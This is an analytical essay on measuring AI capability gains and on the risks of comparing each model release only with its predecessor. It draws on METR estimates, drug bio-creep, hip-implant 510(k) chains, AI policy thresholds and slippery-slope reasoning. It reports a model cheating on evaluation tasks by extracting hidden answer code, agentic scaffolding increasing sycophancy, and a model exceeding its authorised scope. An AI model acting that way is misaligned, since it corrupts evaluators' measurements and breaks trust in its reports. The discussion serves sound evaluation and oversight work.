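In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated a horizon of 214 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5, with a 95 per cent interval from 117 to 480 minutes. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the estimate was 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. The intervals overlap by more than five hours. Opus 4.5's estimated horizon was about 1.5 times as long as GPT-5's. If the two estimates were independent, a rough calculation on a logarithmic scale suggests that it would have to be about 2.75 times as long for the difference to be statistically significant.

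But the estimates are not independent, because both models attempted the same tasks. Much of each interval's width comes from the choice of tasks, so a paired test, which compares results task by task, could reveal a difference even where the intervals overlap. METR found such a difference when it moved its tests to a new software platform. OpenAI's model o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes on the old platform (interval 49 to 171) and 78 on the new one (39 to 150). The intervals overlap almost completely, but a paired test showed that o3 had done significantly better on the old platform.

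The choice of tasks can also change an estimate by more than the gap between two models. When METR revised its task suite, GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose 55 per cent, from 138 to 214 minutes, although the model had not changed. Opus 4.5's horizon was about 2.1 times GPT-5's on the old tasks but only 1.5 times on the new ones.

The method of analysis also affects the estimated horizon. In March, METR (2026) reported that the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes without the publicly available tasks, mainly because the model had done so well on a few of them. Other reasonable ways of fitting the success curve cut recent models' horizons by up to 35 per cent. A better performance could even have produced a lower score. When METR pretended that Opus 4.6 had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9,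 because without those failures the fitted curve became steeper and crossed the 50 per cent line at a shorter task length.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 26 models. They found that tasks which take people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI, so a model whose horizon rises from 3 minutes to 30 has improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons grew tenfold. Repeated attempts also add less information than their number suggests. In 83 per cent of cases, a model either succeeded in all its attempts at a task or failed in all of them, whereas METR's kind of curve would predict roughly 60 per cent if attempts were independent.

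These uncertainties affect safety decisions. METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a "low-risk incremental improvement" although its horizon could have been anywhere between 75 and 350 minutes. Such a wide interval is weak evidence that the improvement was small, so METR also had to rely on the absence of any worrying change in the model's design, training or access to tools.

### When the set-up matters more than the version

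In June 2026 METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol depended almost entirely on how it scored cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden strategies. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. Under its standard rule, which counts cheating as failure, METR (2026) obtained a horizon of 11.3 hours (interval 5 to 40). Discarding attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement. More tasks would narrow the intervals but would not determine which scoring rule to use. In its summary of the evaluation, METR (2026) adds that the prompts may also affect how often a model cheats.

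The software a model runs in, called its harness, can also have a large effect on test results. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Running the models in a harness that made them act as agents raised their measured sycophancy by 12.8 points on average. A change of harness also accounted for the gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3.

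Ordinary error bars don't include any of these effects, because they cover only chance variation in the questions and answers. If a company changes its prompts or tools between two versions, it can't tell how much of the change in score is due to the model. It should therefore test both versions with the same set-up, and preferably repeat the comparison with more than one set-up, since one designed for the old version may hide what the new version can do. For a dangerous capability, the most relevant score is usually the highest that testers can get from the model.

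Some tests stop registering improvement because they are too easy for the models taking them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. If a model scores 98 per cent on a 100-question test, its successor can get at most two more questions right, and that gain could easily be luck. After a perfect score on ExploitBench, a later version could be much better at hacking and still get the same score. An old test is useful as a fixed baseline only while scores can still rise.

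Developers can add harder tasks, but those have to be hard enough without being impossible. In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues describe capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff did not consider any of the results useful. If a test records only that every version failed, it can't distinguish a version that nearly succeeded from one that made no progress.

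### Differences too large to miss

Many differences are so large that these problems don't matter. In METR's January estimates, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, with an interval from 1.6 to 6.9, and GPT-5's was about 60 times as long. No plausible change to the tasks or the curve would close that gap. Large differences can also appear between consecutive models. OpenAI reports results from a test of whether models stay within their authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its target 48 per cent of the time without production safeguards, and Astra did so 0 per cent of the time. Even with only 20 trials of each model, ten violations against none would happen less than once in 2,000 times if both models had the same violation rate. That would be convincing evidence of improvement on this test, but it would not show that Astra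 never breaks the rules, since 20 clean trials are compatible with a violation rate of up to 14 per cent.

Testers may not need to compare average scores to show that a model *can* do something dangerous. If they confirm that a new version has broken into a well-defended system without help, that single success proves it has the ability, even if its average score is very close to the previous version's. They need large samples to find out how often it would succeed, or to argue from repeated failures that it cannot.

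## What happens when each version is compared only with the one before?

More precise tests would help a committee notice small increases in risk, but increases that it considers acceptable can still add up if each release is compared only with the one before. Regulators of drugs and medical devices have relied on comparisons like this for decades, so their experience is useful evidence about what goes wrong.

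### Drugs that are almost as good as the last

If doctors already have a drug that prevents deaths, it is usually unethical to give half the patients in a trial a placebo. A company can instead run a non-inferiority trial, which tests only whether its new drug is not much worse than the existing one. It works like an equivalence test, except that the confidence interval only has to rule out a loss of effectiveness bigger than the margin.

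GAO's *New Drug Approval* (2010), a report by the US Congress's audit office, reviewed 175 applications for new kinds of drug that companies sent to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) between 2002 and 2009. Forty-three applications included at least one non-inferiority trial. Most of the trials that led to approval used margins between 5 and 20 per cent, and 10 per cent was the most common.

Suppose that 40 per cent of patients recover on a placebo and 80 per cent on drug A, and that the margin is 10 percentage points. Drug B cures 72 per cent and passes a trial against A. Drug C cures 64 per cent and passes against B. Drugs D, E and F cure 56, 48 and 40 per cent, so each is also within 10 points of the drug before it, but F is no better than a placebo. Biostatisticians call this bio-creep.

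Five bad drugs in a row would be very unlikely to all pass. With 500 patients on each drug, the confidence interval extends about 5 percentage points on either side of the measured difference, so B would pass only about 11 per cent of the time. But a drug that cured 78 per cent of patients would pass about 87 per cent of the time, and ten successive losses of 2 points would remove half of A's benefit.

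A drug can pass a non-inferiority trial more easily if the trial is run carelessly. If many patients skip their pills or switch to the other drug, the two groups' results become more similar. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10 per cent of participants switch, the chance of passing a drug that should fail can rise from 2.5 per cent to between 8 and 10 per cent. In a placebo trial, the same carelessness would hide the new drug's benefit, so the company would have a reason to prevent it.

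Some trials use a relative margin, which requires the new drug to keep a set fraction of the old drug's benefit, such as half. In the example, A's benefit over a placebo is 40 points. If every new drug kept exactly half of the last one's benefit, the fifth new drug after A would have a benefit of 1.25 points, which few patients would notice.

### How often does bio-creep happen?

Everson-Stewart and Emerson simulated histories of drug development in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (2010). Each history began with a trial of one effective drug against a placebo and continued with ten non-inferiority trials of new drugs. To pass, a new drug had to keep at least half of its comparator's estimated benefit. They ran 1,000 histories for each set of assumptions and counted those in which a drug with little or no benefit won approval.

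| Assumption | Histories in which an ineffective drug passed |
|---|---|
| Each drug's benefit stays constant from trial to trial | 0 to 6% |
| The share of patients who can benefit varies at random | 0 to 13.3% |
| That share falls steadily | 0 to 16.3% |
| The share falls, and new drugs tend to be slightly worse than the current one | 23.3% in one setting |
| Analysts ignore the uncertainty about the comparator's benefit | up to 48% |

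In most of these simulations, the comparator was the approved drug with the highest *estimated* benefit. Luck can raise an estimate, so the comparator could get worse while seeming to improve. In one setting that Everson-Stewart and Emerson examined closely, ineffective drugs were more likely to pass when the first trial had made the original drug look especially good. The first ineffective drug typically appeared around the ninth trial, so a regulator who checked only the first few trials would have found nothing wrong.

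The steady fall in the third and fourth rows represents patients who find a drug that works for them and stop volunteering for trials. The share of volunteers who could benefit fell from 95 per cent in the first trial to 45 per cent in the last. The old estimate of the comparator's benefit was then too high, and a new drug could match the comparator even when neither did much good. Larger trials helped only to a limited extent, since ineffective drugs still passed in up to 10.2 per cent of histories when each trial recorded five times as many events. When benefits stayed constant, letting companies choose the comparator that gave an ineffective drug its best chance made little difference, which suggests that the system is hard to game in this way.

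In a thesis, Duro examined whether real drugs' benefits stay constant over time. The correlation between a drug's measured advantage over a placebo and the year of the trial ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, with a median of −0.1. So the dangerous assumption of a steady decline seems true of some treatments but not most.

Researchers disagree about how much bio-creep happens in practice. GAO points out that without a placebo group, nobody can tell whether it has occurred, although FDA Law Blog's *GAO Issues Report on Non-Inferiority Studies* (2010) said in its headline that GAO had found no evidence of it. More reassuringly, FDA officials told GAO that later trials would most likely keep the original comparator unless the newer drug had proved superior. The FDA had also marked one newly approved drug as unsuitable as a comparator.

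In *Is there a danger of "biocreep" with non-inferiority trials?*, Beryl and Vach (2011) found results for 63 of 74 completed trials in a US register. The new treatments did slightly better than the old ones on average, so Beryl and Vach concluded that a general decline was not imminent. There could still be a decline in one field that an average over many fields doesn't show.

A later study by the same group is less comforting. In *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, Gladstone and Vach (2014) took the margins and sample sizes of 174 trials and simulated each trial 10,000 times. They assumed that 69 per cent of the treatments entering such trials were truly worse than the existing ones. On that assumption, a treatment that passed a typical trial had a 56 per cent chance of being worse. If only half were worse, the average chance was 36 per cent. These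 figures depend heavily on the starting assumption, and "worse" includes differences too small to matter to a patient. None of these studies identifies a real series of drugs whose effectiveness fell to that of a placebo.

### The ancestors of a hip implant

Medical devices provide a documented chain of such comparisons. Under the 510(k) route, a company can sell a device in the United States if the FDA agrees that it is "substantially equivalent" to an earlier device, called its predicate. That predicate may have reached the market the same way, and so on back to devices already on sale when Congress created the system in 1976.

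*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* by Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), traces the ancestry of DePuy's ASR XL through 95 devices and more than five decades. The ASR XL is an artificial hip in which a metal ball turns in a metal cup. The FDA cleared it in July 2008 without a clinical study. Innolitics' *K080991* (2008), a copy of the FDA's record, lists earlier cups by the same company among the implant's predicates, the devices it was compared with.

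The chain of comparisons went back to three metal hips from before 1976, the McKee-Farrar, the Ring and the Sivash. RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013) quotes the article's explanation that surgeons had stopped using all three long before, because patients needed repeat operations much more often than with other hips. The law still allowed the comparison. Even a recalled device could serve as a predicate if its maker had withdrawn it voluntarily and neither the FDA nor a court had forced it off the market.

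The ASR XL did badly too. About 13 per cent of patients needed another operation within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements in the same British registry. DePuy recalled it worldwide in 2010.

Gradual drift explains only part of this. If the FDA had compared the ASR XL directly with the McKee-Farrar, it would still have been using a hip that surgeons had abandoned as its standard. A fixed baseline is useful only if it was good enough to begin with. The ASR XL also had what Ardaugh and colleagues call a "split predicate". Its surface, its metal-on-metal joint and its large ball each resembled something in an earlier device, but no earlier device had combined all three. A developer could make the same mistake with an AI model by showing that its skills resemble one older model's and its access to tools resembles another's, when no one has tested those skills with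 those tools.

One failed implant doesn't show how often 510(k) devices fail. High-risk devices were supposed to go through a stricter process called premarket approval, but metal-on-metal hips were among 19 types that were still exempt at the end of 2012. The FDA ended the exemption for metal-on-metal total hips in 2016. Many medical devices that use AI still reach the market through the general 510(k) route.

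*FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023) examined the predicates of AI devices that the FDA cleared between 2019 and 2021. More than a third of these devices originated from devices that did not use AI. Adding AI is a bigger change than making a metal ball slightly larger, because software that looks for tumours can miss them in ways that an older image viewer could not. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports on a study which found that companies had tested only three of the 1,357 AI devices on the US market for whether they improved patients' health. The others may work well, and many were probably tested for accuracy, but a chain of equivalence claims is not evidence that they improve patients' health.

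### When does a new AI model need a full assessment?

AI developers face the same choice of comparator whenever they update a model. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, its Responsible Scaling Policy required a comprehensive assessment only if a model was "notably more capable" than the last model that had undergone one. Either of two conditions was enough:

- The model showed at least a fourfold gain in effective compute on automated tests in risky areas. Effective compute combines the amount of training computation with improvements in training methods.
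- Six months' worth of fine-tuning (further training) and other ways of drawing out a model's abilities had accumulated.

Anthropic decided that Opus 4.1 met neither condition relative to Claude Opus 4, released less than three months earlier. It ran some of the tests anyway and kept the same level of safeguards.

Unlike the 510(k) route, this approach compares each new model with the last one that was fully assessed. Suppose each model has 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before. A company that compared each model only with its predecessor would never see a fourfold gain. Compared with the last fully assessed model, the successive releases have 1.5, 2.25, 3.4 and 5.1 times the effective compute, so the fourth triggers a new assessment. The count then starts again from that model. This is much less worrying than an ordinary moving comparison, because the comprehensive assessment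 checks the model against descriptions of dangerous capabilities, not against another model.

A gain of 3.4 times between assessments could be enough to make a model dangerous if the last fully assessed model was already close to a threshold. It would be safer to shorten the interval as models approach one. The rule also relies on cheap automated tests to decide whether the expensive tests are necessary, so a danger that only the expensive tests can detect might go unnoticed until the six months are up.

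The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, contains a similar shortcut. Its safety chapter normally expects independent evaluators to examine a model that could cause large-scale harm, but a company can skip this step if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on lightweight benchmarks that have enough questions for a meaningful comparison. Negligible differences are allowed, as are small gains that do not materially add to the risk. The company must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and know of no other change that would increase the risk.

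Under the Code, a reference model must either have completed the full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. The company must also know enough about the model's design and safeguards, and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. On a strict reading, a model that used the shortcut has not completed the full assessment and can't be the reference for the next one, so a long chain of comparisons could not form.

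The exception for models already on the market resembles the treatment of devices from before 1976. But the Code's last condition would have excluded the McKee-Farrar hip, because its high failure rate gave reasonable grounds to think its risks were unacceptable.

Another EU rule applies when a company modifies someone else's model. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, the company takes on a model provider's duties for the modification if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the company can't find out or estimate how much computation the original took, the cutoff is a third of the relevant compute threshold instead.

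The Commission calls this an indicative criterion, so it leaves some room for judgment. Taken literally, though, it limits each modification separately. If five companies modified a model one after another, each using 30 per cent of the computation that trained the original, none would pass the one-third threshold, but together they would add 150 per cent. Computation is also a weak proxy for the danger of a modification, because someone can remove a model's refusals with very little extra training.

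### Marginal risk and the rising baseline

Comparing a release with what is already available measures its *marginal risk*, the risk it adds. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues developed this approach for models that anyone can download in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They argue that if a model explains something dangerous, one must ask how much more it helps than a search engine or a textbook. They found that most existing research on misuse did not answer this question.

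It is useful to ask how much risk a new model adds, but the answer depends on which models are already available. Suppose that beginners succeed at a dangerous laboratory task 1 per cent of the time with the tools of 2021, and that each new model raises this by half a percentage point over the best model already available. A company that accepts any increase below 1 point would approve every release. After ten releases, beginners would succeed 6 per cent of the time. Every calculation of marginal risk would be correct, but the total increase would be five times the company's limit for a single release. If the company instead allowed no more than 2 points above the 2021 level, it would reject the fifth release. OpenAI's High level for biology already uses a fixed 2021 baseline.

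Rival companies can raise the risk baseline for one another. If one releases a slightly riskier model, the other can match it and claim to have added no risk, then go slightly further next time. Even a reckless release would count as "already available", much as the recalled hips remained valid predicates for new devices.

Defenders of marginal risk can reply that it correctly describes the choice a company faces. If a free model already gives beginners a 5.5 per cent chance, blocking one that gives them 6 per cent prevents a rise of only half a percentage point. That is right if the existing model will stay available. Once people have downloaded a model, nobody can take it back, but a company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it or add safeguards. So it makes sense to treat a downloadable model as a lasting part of the baseline and a rival's hosted model as one that might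 change. Even then, marginal risk measures only what one company's release would add, and a regulator that can influence all the companies should look at the total risk.

### Why use relative comparisons at all?

Banning them would do harm too. The new drug may be safer, cheaper or easier to take, as GAO notes, and some patients would accept a small loss of effectiveness for that. Exjade, a once-daily tablet, treats excess iron after blood transfusions. The only alternative was an infusion that took 8 to 24 hours a day. The FDA rejected the company's proposed non-inferiority margin, but approved Exjade after its own analysis showed that the drug would have beaten a placebo.

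Comparing a new version only with the previous one is also faster, which matters when a developer finds a flaw that lets users get around a model's safeguards. A full assessment of the corrected version could leave the flawed one in use for weeks. The comparison is better here because the new version will replace the old one, and the developer knows exactly what it changed.

The argument is weaker when the new product adds to the old one instead of replacing it. Suppose two models each cause one serious accident per million tasks, but the new one is so cheap that people use it ten times as often. The new model is "similarly safe" per task but will cause ten times as many accidents. A reviewer who accepts a comparison that assumes replacement should check afterwards whether the new model did replace the old one.

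### Fixed baselines, cumulative triggers and full reviews

The most direct fix is to keep the original comparison. *A victim of its own progress*, a paper on migraine trials, recommends basing non-inferiority margins at least partly on the placebo-controlled trials that first showed the comparator worked. In the earlier example, a rule that no drug could be more than 10 points worse than drug A would exclude C, at 64 per cent, however well it did against B.

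The baseline can change over time. FDA officials switch comparators only when the newer drug proves superior, so the standard can rise but not fall. An AI developer could likewise adopt a new reference model only after a full assessment shows that it is at least as safe as the old one. The developer would need to keep the old model working.

Researchers and developers can sometimes avoid the chain of comparisons. For researchers who want to shorten a course of treatment, *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* proposes testing all the durations in a single trial, rather than testing a slightly shorter course against the usual one and then a still shorter course against that. Similarly, a developer can run every version from the past two years through the same tests on the same day.

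A cumulative trigger, like Anthropic's fourfold rule, determines when a quick comparison is no longer enough. It should take into account more than the model's test scores, because an agent that gains access to company email, then to payments, then the power to act without approval may become much more dangerous while the underlying model stays the same. A developer could list all such changes since the last full assessment and require a new assessment when the list reaches an agreed length, or immediately after any change that is serious by itself.

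Some changes happen outside the model, so they don't appear on any list of changes to it. In the drug simulations, the greatest danger came when patients changed but regulators relied on old estimates of a drug's benefit. An AI model could likewise become riskier because criminals find new uses for it or someone builds better tools around it. Periodic full reviews can catch this even if the developer has changed nothing, provided they are thorough. Rita Redberg, who co-wrote the hip implant article, warns in UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013) that even premarket approval doesn't always involve randomised trials.

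Reviewers should also look at what happens after release. Australia's joint replacement registry reported the ASR XL's high rate of repeat surgery in September 2008, two months after the FDA had cleared it as equivalent to its predecessors. A similar registry of AI incidents could reveal frequent, visible harms that comparisons between versions had missed. It would help little with a rare, irreversible accident, which reviewers would have to anticipate with full tests before release.

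## Does the lack of a natural line mean that no line can be drawn?

A rule about when to carry out a full review needs a number. Anthropic's rule required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold gain in effective compute, although a gain of 4.1 times is hardly more worrying than one of 3.9. It would be an example of the continuum fallacy to conclude that the number is meaningless and that Anthropic might as well have had no rule. The fallacy is to infer, because no point on a scale differs importantly from its neighbour, that the ends of the scale do not differ or that any line between them is unjustified.

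### Why neither conclusion follows

The two ends of a scale can differ enormously even if each point differs only slightly from the next. If noon is 100 million times as bright as a moonless midnight, and the light fades by the same proportion every minute, then each of the 720 minutes is only about 2.5 per cent darker than the one before. No single minute turns day into night, even though noon and midnight are easy to tell apart.

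The fallacy is to treat "no important difference" as if it meant "no difference", which is a much stronger claim. An agent's 241st unsupervised minute adds very little to the damage it could do, but another 10,079 minutes can add a great deal.

The other conclusion, that any line is unjustified, relies on the unstated assumption that cases on either side of a justified line must differ importantly. No line on a gradual scale could meet that condition. But a town that turns on its street lamps at 8.15 every evening in late summer doesn't have to show that 8.15 is importantly darker than 8.14. Its timetable is reasonable if the lamps are on for most of the dark hours and a fixed time is cheaper than paying someone to judge the dusk. Turning them on at 8.05 might have worked just as well, though turning them on at noon would not. *Slippery Slope Arguments*, a survey of the philosophical literature,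 makes the same point about speed limits. A limit of 28 or 32 mph might save as many lives as one of 30, but this doesn't matter as long as the limit is roughly right.

Suppose the operator abolishes her 240-minute limit because 240 minutes and 241 are so alike. If she then treats all durations the same, she must either let the agent run alone for a week or never let it run alone. This removes a small inconsistency between neighbouring durations, but it means treating a minute and a week alike. She could instead judge each request separately, but she would still have to say yes or no each time, and her standard might drift.

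The lack of a natural line does give her a reason to consider a gradual response where one is possible, such as checking the agent's actions more often the longer it runs. She should also look for a natural line on some other scale. If the company backs up its files every four hours and overwrites the previous copy, any error the agent makes between backups becomes permanent at the next one. A human check shortly before each backup would then have a clear purpose, even though nothing about the agent itself changes after four hours.

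### Objections to compute thresholds

A model trained with 1.01 × 10^26 operations is no more dangerous than one trained with 0.99 × 10^26. This is the easiest argument against a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, but it applies equally to any other threshold, so it gives no reason to think that this one is useless.

In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado criticises the fixed thresholds in the AI laws of California, New York, Illinois and the European Union. She writes that there is "no strong technical basis" for them, and points out that the Biden administration chose 10^26 in 2023, before any model on the market had reached it. She wants a better threshold, and most of her reasons concern how well the present ones work. If she had instead concluded from these criticisms that lawmakers should have no threshold, she would have come close to the continuum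 fallacy.

Training compute is becoming a worse proxy for what a model can do. As training becomes more efficient, developers need less computation to build a model with the same abilities. If the computation needed halved every year, a model that now takes 10^26 operations to train would take 2.5 × 10^25 in two years. Newer reasoning models also do much of their computation while answering questions, which a count of training operations doesn't include. Maldonado concludes that models with identical capabilities may face different rules.

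The objection that compute may be a poor proxy for danger is different from the complaint about 0.99 and 1.01. Any threshold separates near neighbours. A threshold that uses a poor proxy also separates models that are equally dangerous but far apart on the scale. The objection is sound, and its strength depends on how closely compute and danger are related, which researchers can investigate.

Developers can also build a highly capable model without a large training run of their own, for example by distillation, in which they train a small model to imitate a larger one. New York's law originally covered distilled models, but the legislature removed that provision in March 2026. A threshold that is easy to get round, even unintentionally, may fail to protect people. This is a reason to close the gap, perhaps by counting the larger model's computation too, but it doesn't show that all thresholds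 are useless.

Maldonado also objects that the threshold will soon cover too many models. Grok 3 was the first to pass 10^26 operations, in February 2025, and she cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI of about 30 notable models above that threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If all 200 could help someone cause mass casualties, that would be a reason to regulate them all. But she argues that many will pose no such risk, in which case their developers would pay for audits and reports that protect nobody.

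Whether a threshold costs more than it saves depends on the cost of compliance and the amount of damage it prevents. Suppose compliance costs $1 million a year for each of 200 models, or $200 million in total. If the worst disaster these models could cause would do $1 billion in damage, the rules would have to reduce its yearly probability by 20 percentage points to pay for themselves. If it would do $100 billion in damage, a reduction of 0.2 points would be enough. The cost objection is therefore of the right kind, but it is incomplete because Maldonado estimates neither the costs nor the benefits. California reserves its strictest duties for developers with at least $500 million in revenue, which spares smaller companies much of the cost.

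Her own proposal is a definition that changes as AI advances, covers relatively few models and depends on the capabilities that create the risk. These aims can conflict. A model that can help make a weapon can still do so after 30 better models exist, but it may no longer be among the few at the frontier. A definition that always covers only the leading models would then release it from the rules, even if nobody had shown that it was safe and defences had not improved.

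### Forbidding the first step because the last is bad

The continuum fallacy can make people refuse to draw a line anywhere, while a slippery slope argument can make them reject even a first step because they fear where later steps will lead. Someone might oppose letting an agent run for four hours because the operator will eventually let it run for a week. An opponent of AI laws might say that a duty to report training runs will end in a ban on them. As *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* observes, people generally use slippery slope arguments to oppose a change to the status quo.

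Williams (1995), in *Which slopes are slippery?*, distinguishes two types of slippery slope argument. In a "horrible result" argument, people object to what is at the bottom of the slope. His example is the law that allows experiments on embryos left over from fertility treatment for a limited period. Opponents fear that the period will keep getting longer until scientists experiment on developed embryos. In an "arbitrary result" argument, people object to the slope itself. If they complain only that any stopping place would be arbitrary, the examples of lamps and speed limits are already a reply. For the horrible result, Williams thinks the central question is what people mean when they say that one practice leads to another by a "natural progression".

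They may mean that logic requires it, because no step along the way makes a relevant difference. This is the heap argument, and Asgeirsson explains why no solution to the paradox supports it. A solution can reject tolerance, which is one of the argument's premises, or change the logic so that the conclusion doesn't follow. The only other option is to accept the paradoxical conclusion.

Some logical arguments compare the two ends directly, without a series of small steps. *Slippery Slope Arguments* gives an example from John Keown, who opposes voluntary euthanasia. A doctor who agrees to it has already judged that the patient would be better off dead, and Keown argues that this judgment would equally justify killing patients who cannot consent. This argument does not commit the continuum fallacy, so a critic has to find a relevant difference between the two cases, and many people would say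 that consent is one. Similar reasoning can also support taking the last step. Some writers argue that since schools are allowed to improve pupils' thinking with better teaching and smaller classes, methods that act directly on the brain should be allowed too.

### When slopes really are slippery

"Natural progression" can also mean a prediction about what people will do, which is the kind of slippery slope argument that Asgeirsson respects. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer describes the slippery slope as a contrast between a tolerable solution to a present problem and an intolerable result in some possible future case. Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, defines it as a situation where decision A, which you may like, makes it materially more likely that *others* will bring about B, which you oppose. He therefore thinks people should ask whether other citizens, judges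 and legislators are likely to draw a line between A and B, not just whether someone could. LaFollette, in *Living on a Slippery Slope*, similarly warns that even a good answer to the logical argument may not stop people from sliding.

Volokh's main example is the fear that gun registration will lead to confiscation, which he says could happen in six ways. Registration might change attitudes to gun ownership, seem too small a change to be worth resisting, or give supporters of gun control political momentum. It might discourage people from buying guns, leaving fewer voters who own them. The police would also know which houses to search, and might have legal grounds to search them. He finds only the last two fairly plausible in this case. Someone who says only that "registration leads to confiscation" hasn't said which of the six they expect, and each needs different evidence.

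A slope can be slippery even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose three directors vote on how long an agent may run without human approval. Director 1 would like a human to approve every action, but thinks a four-hour limit is the worst option because the company would pay for supervisors who catch very little.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director 1 | Approve every action | A week | Four hours |
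| Director 2 | Four hours | Approve every action | A week |
| Director 3 | A week | Four hours | Approve every action |

At first, a human approves every action. Directors 2 and 3 vote to allow four hours without approval, and Directors 1 and 3 then vote to extend this to a week. But Directors 1 and 2 would have kept the original rule in a direct vote against the one-week limit. They could still return to it, unless the company has dismissed the people who approved the actions. Volokh calls preferences like Director 1's "multi-peaked" because Director 1 prefers both ends of the scale to the middle. He thinks slippery slopes are unlikely where nobody has such preferences and everyone is fully rational and has unlimited time for politics.

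Other slopes depend on what people compare each new case with. Williams borrows the philosopher Nelson Goodman's example of Han van Meegeren, who forged Vermeers. His forgeries became worse, but experts kept accepting them because they compared each one with a set of "Vermeers" that included his earlier fakes. Once they removed the fakes, it was obvious how bad the later ones were. Courts can slide in a similar way when they extend a precedent slightly and the new decision becomes a precedent itself. Vagueness makes this easier, and Volokh points out in *Judicial-Judicial Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes and the Extension of Precedent* that legal rules are often unavoidably vague at the margins.

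The philosopher Govert den Hartogh finds it odd to predict that our own values will gradually get worse. If we can now see that A is acceptable and B is not, why should we expect to lose that ability? One possible answer comes from the forgeries, where the experts could tell good paintings from bad but still went wrong because of which paintings they compared. Another is that different people may make the later decision.

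A harder problem, according to *Slippery Slope Arguments*, is that a slide from A to B is most believable when the two are very similar, but then whatever is wrong with B is probably wrong with A as well. Opponents should then say openly what they have against A. This is less of a problem when the harm depends on quantity. A four-hour run and a week-long run can be the same kind of activity, yet only the second may be too dangerous.

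Fear of slippery slopes can also lead people to reject a good first step to avoid a bad last one. Volokh suggests that firm limits on later steps can prevent this. If a constitution protects gun ownership, for example, voters can accept a small restriction with less fear that it will lead to a ban. Similarly, a director who fears week-long runs might agree to four hours if extending the limit required a new full assessment.

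### What makes these arguments persuasive

Many textbooks treat slippery slope arguments as a fallacy that persuades people anyway. Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *The Slippery Slope Argument*, tested whether people can tell strong slippery slope arguments from weak ones. Sixty students each rated four arguments, about identity cards, newspaper deliveries to a small shop, euthanasia, and postal deliveries to houses with vicious dogs. The researchers varied how likely the feared outcome seemed and how bad it was. In the likely version of the euthanasia argument, doctors warned that clear guidelines would be hard to write. Students found the arguments more convincing when the outcome seemed more likely and when it was worse.

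Both effects make sense, because a warning deserves more attention if the danger is more probable or more serious. But decision theory multiplies the two, so a given rise in probability should matter more when the outcome is worse. *The Bayesian Approach to Informal Argumentation* (Corner, 2008) pooled four experiments with 313 participants and found no significant evidence of this. In the one experiment where probability and badness did interact, the more probable version scored about 1.5 points higher when the outcome was moderately bad but only 0.7 higher when it was very bad, the reverse of what multiplication predicts. The students responded to both probability and badness, but apparently didn't multiply them.

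In a second experiment, Corner and colleagues looked for a reason why slippery slopes might really occur. They told students that Finland protects areas with unusually many species of large animal. The government had protected areas with 224 and 259 species and refused to protect areas with 114 and 149. Some students learned that it had also protected an area with 194 species, and others that it had protected one with 218. All the students then had to decide about an area with 179 species.

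Eleven of the 15 students who had heard about the protected area with 194 species said that the new area, with 179, also qualified. None of the 15 who had heard about the one with 218 said so. These answers fit a simple rule, which is to treat a new case like the most similar earlier one. The new area is 15 species away from 194 and 30 away from 149, the count for an area the government refused to protect. It is 39 away from 218, so for the second group the refused area was the most similar. Other students read a warning that protecting the area with 194 or 218 species would lead to protecting the one with 179. They rated the warning 4.0 out of 10 on average when the area had 194 species, and 2.6 when it had 218.

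Corner later showed that individuals change their answers too. When 40 students decided twice, only a minority accepted the area with 179 species at first, but half did after learning that the government had protected the one with 194. In a less numerical case he tried, 52 students read about an island that was sorting crimes into those with sentences above and below 20 years. Some saw a warning that if assault with a knife got the shorter sentence, assault with a gun would too, and they rated it 5.0 on average. Students who saw the same warning about assault without a weapon rated it 2.7.

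*The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument* (Corner, Hahn and Oaksford, 2011) reports three experiments in which participants generally found slippery slope arguments stronger when the two ends were similar enough to seem to belong in the same category. Participants' confidence in how they had categorised the cases also predicted how strong they found the argument. Corner and colleagues conclude that many slippery slope arguments have an objective basis, because accepting one case makes people more likely to accept similar ones.

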